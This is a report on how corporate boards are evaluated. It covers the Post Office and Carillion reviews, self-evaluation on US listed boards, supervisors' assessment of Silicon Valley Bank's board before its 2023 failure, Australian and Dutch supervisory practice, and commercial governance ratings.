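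The board meeting Grant Thornton watched had gone well. The reviewers' overall impression was of "a good and capable Board" whose members asked penetrating questions. The distrust came out in the interviews and the survey. Grant Thornton would probably have written a much more favourable report if it had relied on observation alone.

The 2024 review shows that a reviewer paid by the board can deliver a harsh verdict. This was easier than usual because the Post Office was in the middle of a public inquiry, had no permanent chair and was under constant attack in the press. The verdict does not prove that Independent Audit was wrong in 2021, because much of the board had changed by 2024.

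### Carillion's last annual report

Carillion, the British contractor, collapsed in January 2018 with £7 billion of debt. The IoD counts 3,000 lost jobs and 450 public projects thrown into crisis, including hospitals, schools and prisons. Less than a year before the collapse, the company summarised its board evaluation in its annual report, describing the work of its directors and committees as "highly effective" and noting an improvement on the previous year, according to The Irish Times. At the Post Office, the full evaluation reports are available as well as the summaries, and they show how much a summary can leave out.

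Two House of Commons committees investigated Carillion's collapse and published a joint report in May 2018. They held the directors responsible and criticised the non-executives for failing to challenge management.

The regulators took much longer and concentrated on the executives. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the rules on what listed companies tell investors, found that the former chief executive, Richard Howson, had acted recklessly and was knowingly concerned in Carillion's breaches. In January 2026 it fined two former finance directors, Richard Adam (£232,800) and Zafar Khan (£138,900). It fined Howson £237,700 on 16 February, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *FCA final notice* (2026). The FRC, which has powers to discipline accountants, made its own findings of misconduct against the two finance directors in *Findings in relation to Mr Adam and Mr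 Khan* (2026).

Both Carillion finance directors knew of serious trouble in the British construction business and failed to alert the board and the audit committee, according to *FCA* (2026), a summary of the FCA's notices by the law firm CMS. *FCA Rebukes Carillion Over Misleading Financial Statements & Fines Former CEO*, in the trade publication GRC Report, dates the company's breaches from 1 July 2016 to 10 July 2017. Carillion published its last annual report within that period, so the company was praising its board while executives were withholding information from it.

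The non-executives may therefore have been sincere if they thought the board was working well, and an evaluation based on their opinions would have repeated their mistake. The FCA's case does not clear them, because the FCA was enforcing disclosure rules and did not need to decide whether better non-executives would have uncovered the problem. The parliamentary committees blamed the non-executives after the collapse, but did not examine how the board's evaluation had reached its conclusion.

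### The claim about one consultancy

The IoD's *board evaluation* makes the same point about these evaluations that The Irish Times made about Carillion and Wirecard. The IoD's article on board effectiveness reviews makes a stronger claim, that one consultancy cleared the boards of both Carillion and the Post Office shortly before they failed.

None of the outside firms that reviewed the Post Office's board cleared it shortly before the failure, which had begun long before they arrived. *Computer Weekly* had been reporting on the failure since 2009. The chair carried out the 2013 and 2015 reviews herself, and she described the first as the board's first full evaluation. Lintstock's questionnaire came more than three years after Second Sight had reported and about three years before the High Court's ruling. Independent Audit did its review after that ruling and wrote in the opening pages that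 the Post Office had wrongly prosecuted subpostmasters.

Only Carillion's disclosure of who evaluated its board could establish that the company's praise for the board came from a consultancy. Without that disclosure, it would be unfair to link a firm to the collapse.

The IoD also suggests, in a paper quoted in IoD NZ's *Evaluating before the failures*, that robust evaluations might have helped the Post Office's board. That is possible, but the 2013 board was in the middle of an evaluation when Second Sight reported, and a more elaborate questionnaire would have made little difference. To help, an evaluator would have had to choose a current and uncomfortable subject, such as the complaints about Horizon, and ask each director what they knew about it, who had told them and what they had done next.

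### Whether the comparison is fair

Reviewers can reply that nobody hired them to detect scandals. Independent Audit aimed to offer suggestions for the future, Grant Thornton said it was not conducting an audit, and the Chartered Governance Institute says that reviews do not provide assurance. This defence is partly reasonable, because the courts needed years to establish whether Horizon was reliable, and a consultant with a few weeks and a limited fee could not have done so.

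It works less well for reviews that give a verdict on the board, such as "8 out of 10" or "highly effective". Perkins intended to send her 2013 report to the Shareholder Executive, the government body that then looked after the state's stake in the Post Office, and she wrote that the shareholder "should be pretty pleased". The owner was going to take the report as reassurance, whatever the review was for.

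The defence also doesn't explain why the reviews did so little to improve the board. A board that wants to improve can learn most from the hardest problem it faces. In July 2013 Perkins proposed brisker meetings and asked whether the board could discuss financial performance at every other meeting. These were sensible ways to save time, but they would not have helped the directors read Second Sight's report more carefully. Reviewers again encouraged the board to step back from operational detail in 2015 and 2021, as did Grant Thornton in 2024. This is generally good advice for non-executives, but the injustice at the Post Office was in the operational detail, and a reviewer who had not looked into it could not know which details the board could safely leave to managers.

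A more serious objection is that both companies were selected because they failed. The Post Office's reviews are public only because of the scandal, and there would be no inquiry into a board that received a damning private report, replaced its chair and avoided a disaster. These cases therefore cannot show how often reviews are wrong.

These reviews are better evidence of how a review can go wrong. The list of people Perkins interviewed, the subjects she left out and the limits of Independent Audit's scope are all documented, and they don't depend on what happened to the company afterwards. A review of another board using the same methods would have the same gaps, whether or not the board had anything to hide.

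The government owns other companies whose boards are also reviewed, so it could find out how common the problem is. It could gather the confidential reports from a past period, remove the names and ask assessors who do not know what happened next to identify the weak boards. If the assessors did no better than chance, the reports would be of little use to the government as an owner, even if the directors had found them helpful.

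## Annual self-evaluation on the boards of US listed companies

In 2013 the Post Office's chair assessed her board by interviewing her colleagues. Large American companies also mostly have their boards evaluate themselves, and those listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) must do so every year.

### What the rule requires

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) introduced the requirement for annual board evaluations in 2002 in response to the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, according to *Assessing Board Performance*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, approved the final rules the following year (NYSE, 2003). Under section 303A.09 of the exchange's Listed Company Manual, a company must adopt governance guidelines that cover board evaluation, and the board should evaluate itself at least once a year "to determine whether it and its committees are functioning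 effectively".

The section prescribes no method, so either a ten-minute form or a week of interviews would satisfy it. Unlike the UK Code, it does not call for an outside reviewer. It also does not call for any assessment of individual directors. Under the current text of the NYSE (2026) manual, the company must post its guidelines on its website but can keep the evaluation results private. Other sections require the audit, pay and nominating committees to review their own performance annually, and the nominating committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to oversee the evaluation of the board.

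Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, has no such rule. Many of its companies evaluate their boards anyway, partly to show shareholders that they take governance seriously, as an adviser explains in Korn Ferry's *Board Directors and their Missing Report Cards* (2024).

All but six boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, reported some kind of evaluation in 2025, according to Spencer Stuart's *Board Evaluation Best Practices* (2026). Since good and weak boards both evaluate themselves, an investor learns almost nothing from knowing that a board does so. Knowing what the board changed afterwards might be more useful, but Korn Ferry's *Annual State of Board Evaluations in the U.S 2025* (2025) reports that the share of companies disclosing this has fallen. In an earlier Korn Ferry count, only 24% did, mostly in generic terms. Both firms recruit directors and sell board evaluations,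 so they gain if boards decide that their own efforts are inadequate.

### A typical exercise

In the usual sequence, according to Spencer Stuart, the nominating committee first decides what the evaluation will cover, who will collect the answers and who will see them. Directors then fill in a questionnaire or have individual interviews with the chair, a committee head or an outsider. Senior executives may give their views too. The board discusses the findings, agrees on a few changes and checks on progress six to twelve months later. Korn Ferry found that among the S&P 500 companies that disclosed their process in 2024, 52% used a written questionnaire and 51% held interviews.

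A questionnaire commonly asks directors to score statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are invented examples:

- Directors receive board papers in good time.
- Directors feel free to challenge management.
- The board has the right mix of skills.
- The board oversees the company's main risks effectively.

Directors can mark the board down only for failures they know about. The directors of the imaginary ferry company could honestly give themselves a five on every line, because they have not heard of any risk they neglected.

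The format also favours high marks. Each statement describes something that any respectable board does, and directors don't have to give examples. A director who gives a low mark may have to defend it to eight colleagues, who can often guess who gave it, whereas nobody has to defend a five. Averaging then hides most of the dissent. If eight directors give the board a five on risk and the ninth, who has wondered about the missing 5% of maintenance, gives it a two, the board sees an average of 4.7 and goes on to the next item.

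Directors rate their boards highly even in surveys that their colleagues will never read. In the summer of 2016, researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business and The Miles Group surveyed 187 directors of public and private companies. Almost half rated their board 4 out of 5 for effectiveness, according to Posner, who writes about company law. 75% called their board very or extremely effective, 20% called it moderately effective, and about 5% gave it a lower rating.

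The same respondents were much less flattering when asked about particular behaviour. Posner reports that 47% agreed at least somewhat that their colleagues were too quick to reach consensus, and 53% that colleagues kept their views to themselves while management was in the room. Boards could therefore get more informative answers by asking narrower questions.

### What directors think of their colleagues

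In the Stanford survey, which David Larcker, Taylor Griffin, Stephen Miles and Brian Tayan wrote up in 2017, 89% of directors thought their board had the skills and experience it needed, but the typical director also thought that at least one colleague should leave the board (*How Board Evaluations Fall Short*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Only 55% of the companies that evaluated their boards assessed directors individually, and only 36% of directors thought their company did this very accurately.

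Some of the study's bleaker figures count only the strongest answers. For example, 23% of directors strongly agreed that their board gives direct and constructive feedback, but only 27% did not agree at all, so about half were in between. The study's commercial partner was The Miles Group, a consulting firm founded by Miles, and the study's recommendations include coaching plans for individual directors.

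Stanford's finding about the typical director is hard to reconcile with a larger survey from the same year. Posner notes that the accountancy and consulting firm PwC surveyed more than 800 directors in 2016, and 35% wanted at least one colleague replaced. Stanford's sample was small and included private companies. "Typical" may also refer to an average, which a few directors who wanted several colleagues replaced could raise.

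A majority of directors now hold this view. In PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025), 55% of the 633 directors of US public companies who answered the question held it, up from 47% in 2021. The share was still 55%, among 597 directors, in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026).

The share of respondents who think a director should be replaced depends heavily on who is asked. In 2025, only 29% of nominating committee chairs, who would have to act on a weak director, told Spencer Stuart that one or more should be replaced. In a late 2024 survey of 520 top managers at public companies, 93% said so, according to a news story by Binnie. Managers have their own reasons to dislike directors, and many see little of the board. In a later survey of 524 executives, only 10% attended every board meeting (Morrison, 2026, *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness*).

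These complaints are only partly about oversight. Of the directors who wanted someone replaced in 2025, 41% said the person did not contribute meaningfully to discussions and 34% cited long tenure. Only 16% of them, or fewer than one in ten of all the directors who answered, said the person was reluctant to challenge management. Removing the directors whom their colleagues want replaced might therefore not make a board any better at finding out what management is doing.

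### Reading the surveys

PwC's headline figures on board evaluations need careful interpretation. PwC reports that 78% of directors do not believe their board's assessment gives a complete picture of its performance. It showed 580 directors a list of statements and asked them to tick those they agreed with. Only 22% ticked the one about a complete picture, and PwC counted everyone else as disagreeing, although leaving a box unticked is a weak form of criticism. On the same list, 68% ticked "We have an effective assessment process", a result PwC left out of its headline figures. Both results may be accurate, since a process can be useful but incomplete.

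The same method probably explains some of the variation in estimates of how many boards assess individual directors. In PwC's survey, 27% of directors ticked that statement. In a 2024 Spencer Stuart poll, 62% of directors said their boards assessed individual directors, and 48% of S&P 500 companies disclosed doing so in 2025, up from 38% a decade earlier. The S&P 500 figures are the most reliable because they come from published documents, though a disclosed assessment may be little more than a short chat with the chair.

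PwC's figures for how many directors consider their board's evaluation perfunctory are just as unstable. In 2021, 52% of directors called their assessments a "check the box" exercise (Fortune, 2021). In 2025, only 17% ticked a similar statement. Boards are unlikely to have improved that much in four years, so a difference in the question's wording or format is a better explanation.

### Why directors hold back

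The first possible explanation is that directors are reluctant to criticise colleagues. Larcker told Korn Ferry that directors "don't have much taste" for telling each other they are doing badly. When *PwC's Annual Survey* (Morrison, 2025) asked why boards had not replaced weak directors, 25% of respondents blamed collegiality or personal relationships and 21% said that replacing someone was awkward or time-consuming. Another 26% chose "other", so PwC's list may have missed some important reasons. Directors do seem to want feedback themselves. According to RHR's *Sustaining Boardroom Performance* (2016), nine in ten would value it, but only 39% of boards provided it.

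If reluctance is the problem, an outside interviewer should help, and some evidence suggests this is so. In PwC's 2025 survey, 81% of directors whose boards used an outside facilitator called the process effective, which implies about 64% among the rest. But boards that pay for a facilitator may already take evaluation more seriously. Reluctance also cannot explain everything, since a director can write that the whole board understands cyber risk poorly without singling anyone out.

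A second explanation is that directors see no point in making an effort because little happens afterwards. Only 47% of directors in PwC's 2025 survey agreed that there was enough follow-up. After their last assessment, 27% of boards changed nothing, 29% decided to add expertise and 28% gave feedback to management on the board's papers. Only 9% set clearer expectations for directors' performance.

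Many people call the evaluation a formality, yet 13% of boards took the serious step of not renominating a director, up from 8% in 2016, when only about half of boards made any change. Boards now act on evaluations more often, but complaints about colleagues have also grown. Inaction may be a result of bland evaluations as well as a cause, because a board whose forms are full of top scores has nothing to act on.

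### Written criticism and the courts

Lawyers offer a third explanation. If a director writes that the board does not understand the company's main risk, a shareholder's lawyer could quote it in court. A shareholder who sues can ask for such documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side hands over relevant material.

In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can also obtain company documents before they sue. Section 220 of the state's corporation law allows them to inspect "books and records" for a proper purpose, which includes investigating wrongdoing if they can show a credible basis for suspecting it. Shareholders used this right to prepare their case against Boeing's directors. The statute formerly did not define "books and records", so judges decided what a company had to produce, and sometimes ordered it to hand over emails when the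 formal documents gave too little information.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The statute now lists the records they can request, including the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received in connection with the board's actions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get records that aren't on the list, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

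Self-evaluation forms are not on the list. A summary that the board considered before reorganising its committees might count as board material, while forms that only a lawyer read probably would not. The amendments leave ordinary discovery in place, so plaintiffs could still obtain the forms once a lawsuit is under way. The company may then argue that the forms are confidential legal advice, which is easier to argue if its lawyers ran the evaluation. The Stanford researchers note that in-house or outside lawyers often carry out the part of the evaluation that checks structures and procedures.

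Fear of litigation gives boards a good reason to prefer interviews to forms and to keep the written summary mild, but it is a less convincing explanation for the high scores. The Post Office's chair gave its board eight out of ten, even though the directors had little to fear from shareholder lawsuits because the British government was the only shareholder. American directors also do not seem to have become much franker since Delaware changed the law. In 2026, 49% told PwC that their evaluations were not candid enough, though this figure cannot show whether candour rose or fell because PwC had changed its question since 2025.

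The best-supported explanation is that directors are reluctant to have the conversation, and fear of lawsuits gives them a respectable reason to avoid it.

### What only the directors know

A large advantage of self-evaluation is that directors know things about the board that no outsider can observe. They know who has read the papers, whose opinion settles an argument, and whether someone dropped an objection after a phone call the night before. They also know what they failed to say. In PwC's 2025 survey, 24% of directors said they could make their board more effective by being more willing to speak up, and 12% by spending more time preparing. An outside reviewer who watched a single meeting would find it hard to tell whether a silent director agreed or was holding back an objection.

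Many directors sit on more than one board and can compare them. Self-evaluation is cheap enough to repeat every year, and directors can use it to fix ordinary problems quickly. If the board papers are too long, for example, they can tell the chief executive at the next meeting. Even a dull questionnaire can reveal something important, as the Post Office's did when it showed low scores for reviewing past decisions.

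A board that wanted to use this knowledge would ask directors about specific events instead of virtues, such as which board papers they had not understood that year, or what they had learned from the press or staff before management told them. The ferry company's directors didn't know about the fire pumps, but each knew whether they could explain what "95% of planned maintenance complete" left out, and an evaluation form could have included that question.

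## How bank supervisors assess boards, and the case of Silicon Valley Bank

Bank directors may fill in the same questionnaires as other directors, but they also answer to government examiners, because governments insure bank deposits and lose money when a bank fails. Newell (2023), a banking lawyer, told Congress in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* that the United States has a permanent staff of federal employees who inspect banks while they are still in business and tell them to correct practices that threaten their finances.

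### What a supervisor can do

An external reviewer sees the papers and people the client agrees to, and can only recommend changes. An examiner can demand board papers, internal audits and risk models, and can question staff well below the board. At the ferry company, an examiner who wondered about "95% of planned maintenance complete" could ask for a list of the other 5%.

Examiners can also ask several large banks the same questions, which the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) calls a horizontal examination. Comparing the banks helps examiners tell an ordinary weakness from a serious one.

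Bank supervisors can insist on changes. An examiner may begin by raising a concern in conversation. The next step is a written finding, called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. If the bank still doesn't act, the supervisor can negotiate a private agreement known as a memorandum of understanding, issue a public order or impose a fine. Examiners also rate each bank, and poor ratings can stop it from opening branches or buying other companies.

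Supervisors keep nearly all of their assessments of boards secret. Newell notes that US agencies treat unauthorised disclosure of supervisory information as a crime, so outsiders usually know as little about an examination as about a private board review. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is an exception because the Fed published many of its letters to the bank after it failed in March 2023. But the Fed released only those relevant to the causes of the failure, which, as Newell points out, makes it hard to tell how much time examiners spent on other subjects.

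### Satisfactory ratings until 2021

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021, as clients deposited the money they had raised from investors.

Examiners rate American banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known together as CAMELS. Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. SVB received a 2 (satisfactory) for management and a 1 for liquidity every year from 2017 to 2021. Examiners also assessed its board and senior management as "effective" in this period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the review it published in April 2023.

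In 2019 the same examiners told the bank that it still needed to make significant efforts to bring its risk management into line with the Fed's guidance, and in 2020 they described its independent risk function as immature and lacking authority. They left the management rating unchanged because the bank was making good profits and none of the weaknesses had yet cost it anything. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that examiners in 2018 cited the bank's sound finances as evidence of satisfactory oversight by the board. They were judging the board by the bank's results, which in those years depended heavily on a boom in venture capital.

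They also had little time. The hours the Fed spent supervising SVB fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while the bank's assets rose from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion. The recommended time for SVB's liquidity was just 50 hours a year, based on a planning model that the Fed had developed for small community banks. When the pandemic began, the Fed cancelled five planned examinations because it considered SVB low-risk.

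In mid-2021 a larger and more experienced team took over because SVB had passed the $100 billion threshold for closer supervision. The team's first examination, of liquidity, produced six findings that November. The team considered downgrading the bank's governance rating immediately, but the previous team had rated governance satisfactory only a few months before. Officials postponed the ratings so that the new team could gather more evidence. Staff later told the Fed's reviewers that in those years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

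### The letter of 31 May 2022

The examination of governance began in March 2022. The bank's federal and state supervisors, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2022), sent the directors the results in a ten-page letter. The examiners looked at how the board held senior managers to account, who sat on it, how it organised its committees and how good its information was. They applied the Fed's 2021 guidance on board effectiveness and its rules for large banks. They also examined the bank's risk management and internal audit.

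They concluded that the board had not provided effective oversight, and supported this with specific criticisms:

- The directors had not made senior managers fix known weaknesses, even after internal audits, earlier examinations and breaches of the bank's own risk limits had pointed to them.
- Executives' performance reviews and bonuses took little account of how well they managed risk.
- The board lacked members with experience of managing risk at a large bank, and its recruitment process did not address the gap.
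- Risk reports were limited and inconsistent, and several committees shared responsibility for them, so the board had no overall view. The directors did not press management for anything better.
- The board's risk committee had not held private sessions with the chief risk officer.
- The risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, whose job was to check on management.
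- The audit committee had not effectively challenged the chief auditor, who left the independent risk function out of the audit plans for 2020 and 2021.

These points are far more exact than "8 out of 10" or "highly effective". The bank could have disproved several of them by producing minutes or a bonus formula. An examiner with legal access can find out whether a committee ever spoke to the chief risk officer alone, without having to ask directors to rate their independence from one to five.

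The examiners issued three urgent findings, on the board, the risk management programme and internal audit. Each required a plan by 31 August 2022, which SVB could produce without selling any bonds. The board's plan had to cover holding managers accountable, private meetings with the heads of risk and audit, committee structure and reporting, recruitment, and training for directors, and the board could set its own timetable for each. Management and internal audit had to compare the bank's practices with those of other large banks and plan how to close the gaps.

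### From the letter to the failure

The bank took the criticism seriously. Its chief executive had already decided to replace the chief risk officer, who left in April, but a successor did not arrive until December. The bank also hired risk managers from large banks. At the end of August the directors received a summary of the gaps in the risk programme, two years after the bank had first tried to identify them with consultants.

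On 17 August 2022 the supervisors lowered SVB's management and overall ratings from 2 to 3. They rated the parent company's governance and controls "deficient-1", the third of four grades. The following month the Fed told the company it was no longer "well managed" and restricted its acquisitions. Officials also began to draft a memorandum of understanding but were still revising it when the bank failed.

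In the same August letter, supervisors lowered SVB's liquidity rating only from 1 to 2, which is still satisfactory, and described the bank's buffer as sufficient. According to the Fed's review, SVB's own stress test at the end of that month showed it about $18 billion short of the liquid assets it would need to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. Managers and supervisors treated this as an "operational shortfall". In October, management changed some of the test's assumptions, which made the shortfall look smaller.

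The main danger was the bank's bonds. Customers could withdraw most deposits at any time, and 94% of the money was above the deposit insurance limit, so they had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Fed raised its main rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Between March and July, SVB removed its hedges against rising rates because it expected rates to fall. Unrealised losses on the bonds it intended to hold to maturity rose from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, almost as much as the bank's capital of $15.5 billion.

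On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. They asked for another $100 billion the day after, and the California regulator closed the bank. The government later estimated that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

### What the letter left out

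The letter's findings on the board contain nothing about interest rates, uninsured deposits or the bond portfolio. Liquidity appears only in a reference to the previous year's findings. The examiners correctly warned that emerging risks might go undetected without effective risk management, but the same warning would apply to any badly governed bank.

SVB measured how a rise in interest rates would affect its long-term value, and the result exceeded the bank's limit most of the time from September 2020 to October 2022. Directors on the risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the Fed found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The board's statement of risk limits covered the effect of interest rates on the next year's income but not on the bank's long-term value. In May 2022 the examiners criticised the statement for lacking adequate measures of risk from models, suppliers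 and staffing, but did not mention this omission.

Other examiners had noticed the breaches during the annual examinations but never issued a formal finding about them. In those examinations, one person might cover interest rates, the bond portfolio and liquidity in two or three weeks. In April 2022, while the governance examination was under way, management began assuming that customers would keep their deposits for longer. This temporarily reduced the reported breach, although the bank still held the same bonds and deposits.

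The team had discussed examining interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it to 2023 to make room for the governance and liquidity examinations. Assessing the board therefore helped delay the examination most likely to have exposed the danger.

Starting with governance made sense at the time, because a board that asked better questions might have dealt with interest rates and many other risks, and rates had only just begun to rise. But in June 2022 the Fed's surveillance staff in Washington named SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrealised losses, and warned that such banks might have to sell at a loss if depositors left. The examiners in San Francisco did not change their plans. Supervisors issued their first formal finding on interest rates in November, after the bank's income had fallen although its model had predicted a rise. Even then they delayed lowering the bank's market risk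 rating so that they could issue it with the full set of ratings in early 2023, but SVB failed before they did.

### Who was to blame

The Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of its review on 28 April, seven weeks after the failure. It blamed SVB's directors and managers first, and then its own supervisors, who had not fully understood the bank's vulnerabilities and had not done enough about those they found. It also blamed a shift under earlier Fed leaders towards less assertive supervision.

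Newell disputed that last point, arguing that examiners had been assertive enough, but about the wrong things. Of SVB's 31 open findings, 13 concerned information technology and security, six liquidity and one interest rates. Newell was a fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, and banks would like fewer findings about their procedures. Counting findings is also a poor way to judge how serious they were.

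The Fed's inspector general had no such interest and partly agreed with him. Staff told the inspector general that the large-bank team concentrated on risk management processes and paid less attention to the bank's finances. The earlier team had done the opposite, and had excused weak oversight because the finances looked good. Examiners needed to consider both together, by identifying the largest risk on the balance sheet and asking what the directors knew about it.

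The inspector general also thought that supervisors had missed several chances to lower the ratings sooner. In autumn 2021, interest rates were near zero and SVB still had its hedges, so a board under pressure could have reduced the risk cheaply. By August 2022, most of the cheap ways to do so were gone. The supervisors' diagnosis of the board was correct but late, and they required only paperwork in response. The Fed's reviewers said that, in May 2022, supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action that limited the bank's risk-taking while it repaired its governance.

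Nobody above the examiners noticed the problem either. Fed staff in Washington rate each regional Reserve Bank's supervision, and for 2022 they gave the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks the top rating, "strong". They praised the team supervising SVB for focusing on risk management, board effectiveness and internal audit.

Secrecy made it harder to act on the ratings. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. The inspector general found no conflict of interest, according to American Banker's *SF Fed wanted to boot SVB's Becker from board before failure*. But senior officials considered removing Becker after discussing the downgrade, the ABA Banking Journal reported, and decided against it partly because his departure might have signalled to the market that the bank was in decline.

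### Australia's self-assessments and proposed reviews

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, had already investigated a bank whose profits hid weak oversight. In 2017 the government's financial intelligence agency accused Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, of breaking money-laundering laws, and APRA appointed a three-person panel to examine the bank's governance and culture. The panel reported in 2018 that continued financial success had made the bank complacent, and that the board and its committees had overseen non-financial risks inadequately. APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had fixed the problems. Holding extra capital costs a bank money from the first day, so Commonwealth Bank's directors had a stronger reason to act quickly than SVB's did.

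APRA then asked 36 institutions to assess themselves against the panel's findings. It reported in 2019 that many had similar weaknesses, but that their boards and senior leaders rated their own performance favourably, which it thought might be a blind spot. Later that year it raised the capital requirements of three other large banks by A$500 million each. GRIP's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* classes such self-assessments as off-site work, unlike the on-site reviews the Dutch carry out. A supervisor can cover dozens of institutions this way, but has to rely on what their directors are willing to write, much as an American board does when it evaluates itself.

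In March 2025 APRA proposed that significant financial institutions hire a third party at least every three years to assess the board, its committees and individual directors, as the National Law Review reported. After a consultation, APRA softened some other proposals, for example raising the suggested limit on a non-executive's tenure from 10 years to 12. APRA kept the three-yearly external review in its draft standard of June 2026, according to Allens' *APRA's most significant governance reforms in years are now open for consultation* (2026). Submissions closed on 28 August. Under the original timetable, reported in MPA's *APRA proposes governance reforms*, the rules would take effect by 2028.

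The proposal resembles the UK rule and carries the same risk that reviewers will try to please the people who hire them. APRA, by contrast, has legal powers to obtain documents. If it reads the full reports and compares them with what its own examiners know, it is more likely to catch a reviewer who praises a weak board. However, directors may say less to a reviewer whose report will go to the regulator.

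### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), examines directors' behaviour more closely than either the Fed or APRA. After the 2008 crisis, it decided that supervision based on facts and figures was no longer enough, and in 2010 it began to examine "the people who pull the strings" (DNB, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*). It hired organisational psychologists and specialists in change management, who interview and survey directors and sit in on board meetings to see how the group makes decisions.

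DNB's examiners look for problems that don't appear in board minutes. *Leading by example*, published by DNB, mentions factions that pursue only their own interests, and directors too shy to give an opinion. According to DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*, examiners look for behaviour that is harming the business or could harm it, and address whatever creates an undesirable risk. DNB does not hold every institution to one model of a good culture.

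An early count on VoxEU, an economic policy website, found 52 such examinations, at 20 banks, 16 insurers, 10 pension funds and 6 trust offices. Supervisors have also used the method on other European institutions since 2014, and it is now part of euro area banking supervision, as DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* explains.

DNB argues in *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* that poor results often follow from risky behaviour, so watching behaviour allows it to step in early. This is plausible, but it is the supervisor's account of its own work. Its findings on each institution are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the boards that worried the psychologists later did worse than other boards.

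A psychologist observing SVB's full board might have seen no sign of trouble, because the directors apparently did not know about the interest-rate breaches. In the risk committee, the psychologist could have watched directors receive a report that the bank was over its limit yet again, and noted whether anyone asked why. If no one did, the psychologist would have needed to understand the measure, or sit beside someone who did, to recognise the silence as a problem.

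### Whether governance ratings predict failure

Supervisors lowered SVB's management rating seven months before the bank collapsed. The change was in the right direction, but the rating had stayed at 2 for the previous five years, while the bank quadrupled in size and examiners listed its weaknesses. SVB's overall rating in August 2022 was 3, which by definition means that a bank is unlikely to fail. One bank's record cannot show how well the ratings predict failure, and a study of many banks would have to separate the effect of governance from that of thin capital or bad loans.

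APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that almost 80% of the institutions under heightened supervision had underlying governance problems, according to Insurance Business' *APRA proposes tougher governance rules for financial institutions*. APRA's *Governance Review Consultation Paper* (2026) also states that institutions under stress often have weak governance.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without the share of institutions not in trouble that also had governance problems. If that share were 20%, governance problems would be four times as common among troubled institutions, and finding them would be a useful warning. If it were 60%, they would be only about 1.3 times as common. The figure may also be partly circular, since governance problems are one reason to supervise an institution more closely. APRA presumably knows the share among its other institutions and could publish it without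 naming them.

The US has reduced the weight of a single bad rating. When SVB's parent company was downgraded, a large bank holding company lost its "well managed" status if it was deficient in any one of three areas: capital, liquidity, or governance and controls. In November 2025 the Fed changed the rule so that a company with one "deficient-1" rating can keep that status if its other two ratings are acceptable. In August 2022 SVB's parent was rated deficient-1 in governance and acceptable in the other two areas, so under the new rule it would not have lost that status because of its governance rating. The 3 that examiners gave the bank itself would still have counted against it.

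## Whether commercial governance ratings predict anything

Commercial raters sell their ratings of boards to investors, whereas bank supervisors keep theirs secret. By 2008 anyone could look up one commercial score on Yahoo Finance, according to Governance Intelligence's *Much ado about nothing* (2008). Raters score thousands of companies before anyone knows how those companies will fare, so researchers can test whether the scores predict outcomes, which they can seldom do with private board reviews.

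The governance ratings business grew quickly after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest rater, also advises shareholders how to vote. It sold for $40 million in 2002, and five years later the risk firm RiskMetrics bought it for an estimated $550 million. These figures come from *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008), the first independent test of several raters side by side. Larcker also worked on the Stanford survey of directors described earlier.

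### From public facts to a score

ISS based its Corporate Governance Quotient (CGQ) on facts from surveys and company filings. These facts covered the board, the audit, pay, share ownership and takeover defences (rules that make it harder to buy a company against its board's wishes). ISS said it ran more than 4,000 statistical tests of how such facts related to 16 measures of risk and performance. It kept about 64 of the facts and weighted each by its correlation with risk and past performance. It then ranked companies against others in the same industry, so a CGQ of 80 meant a company scored better than about 80% of its peers.

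A much simpler, invented scheme might give a company 40 points if most directors are independent, 20 if none has served more than ten years, 20 if it has no takeover defences and 20 if executives' pay depends on long-term results. The imaginary ferry company would get the first 40 points and could easily get the other 60, because no public filing mentions its failing fire pumps.

Analysts at GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) answered several hundred questions about each company with yes, no or not disclosed. GMI weighted the answers by how much investors cared about them and scored the company from 1 to 10. The Corporate Library's analysts graded companies from A to F using their own judgement rather than a checklist. Audit Integrity based its AGR rating mainly on financial statements, which it searched for patterns associated with fraud.

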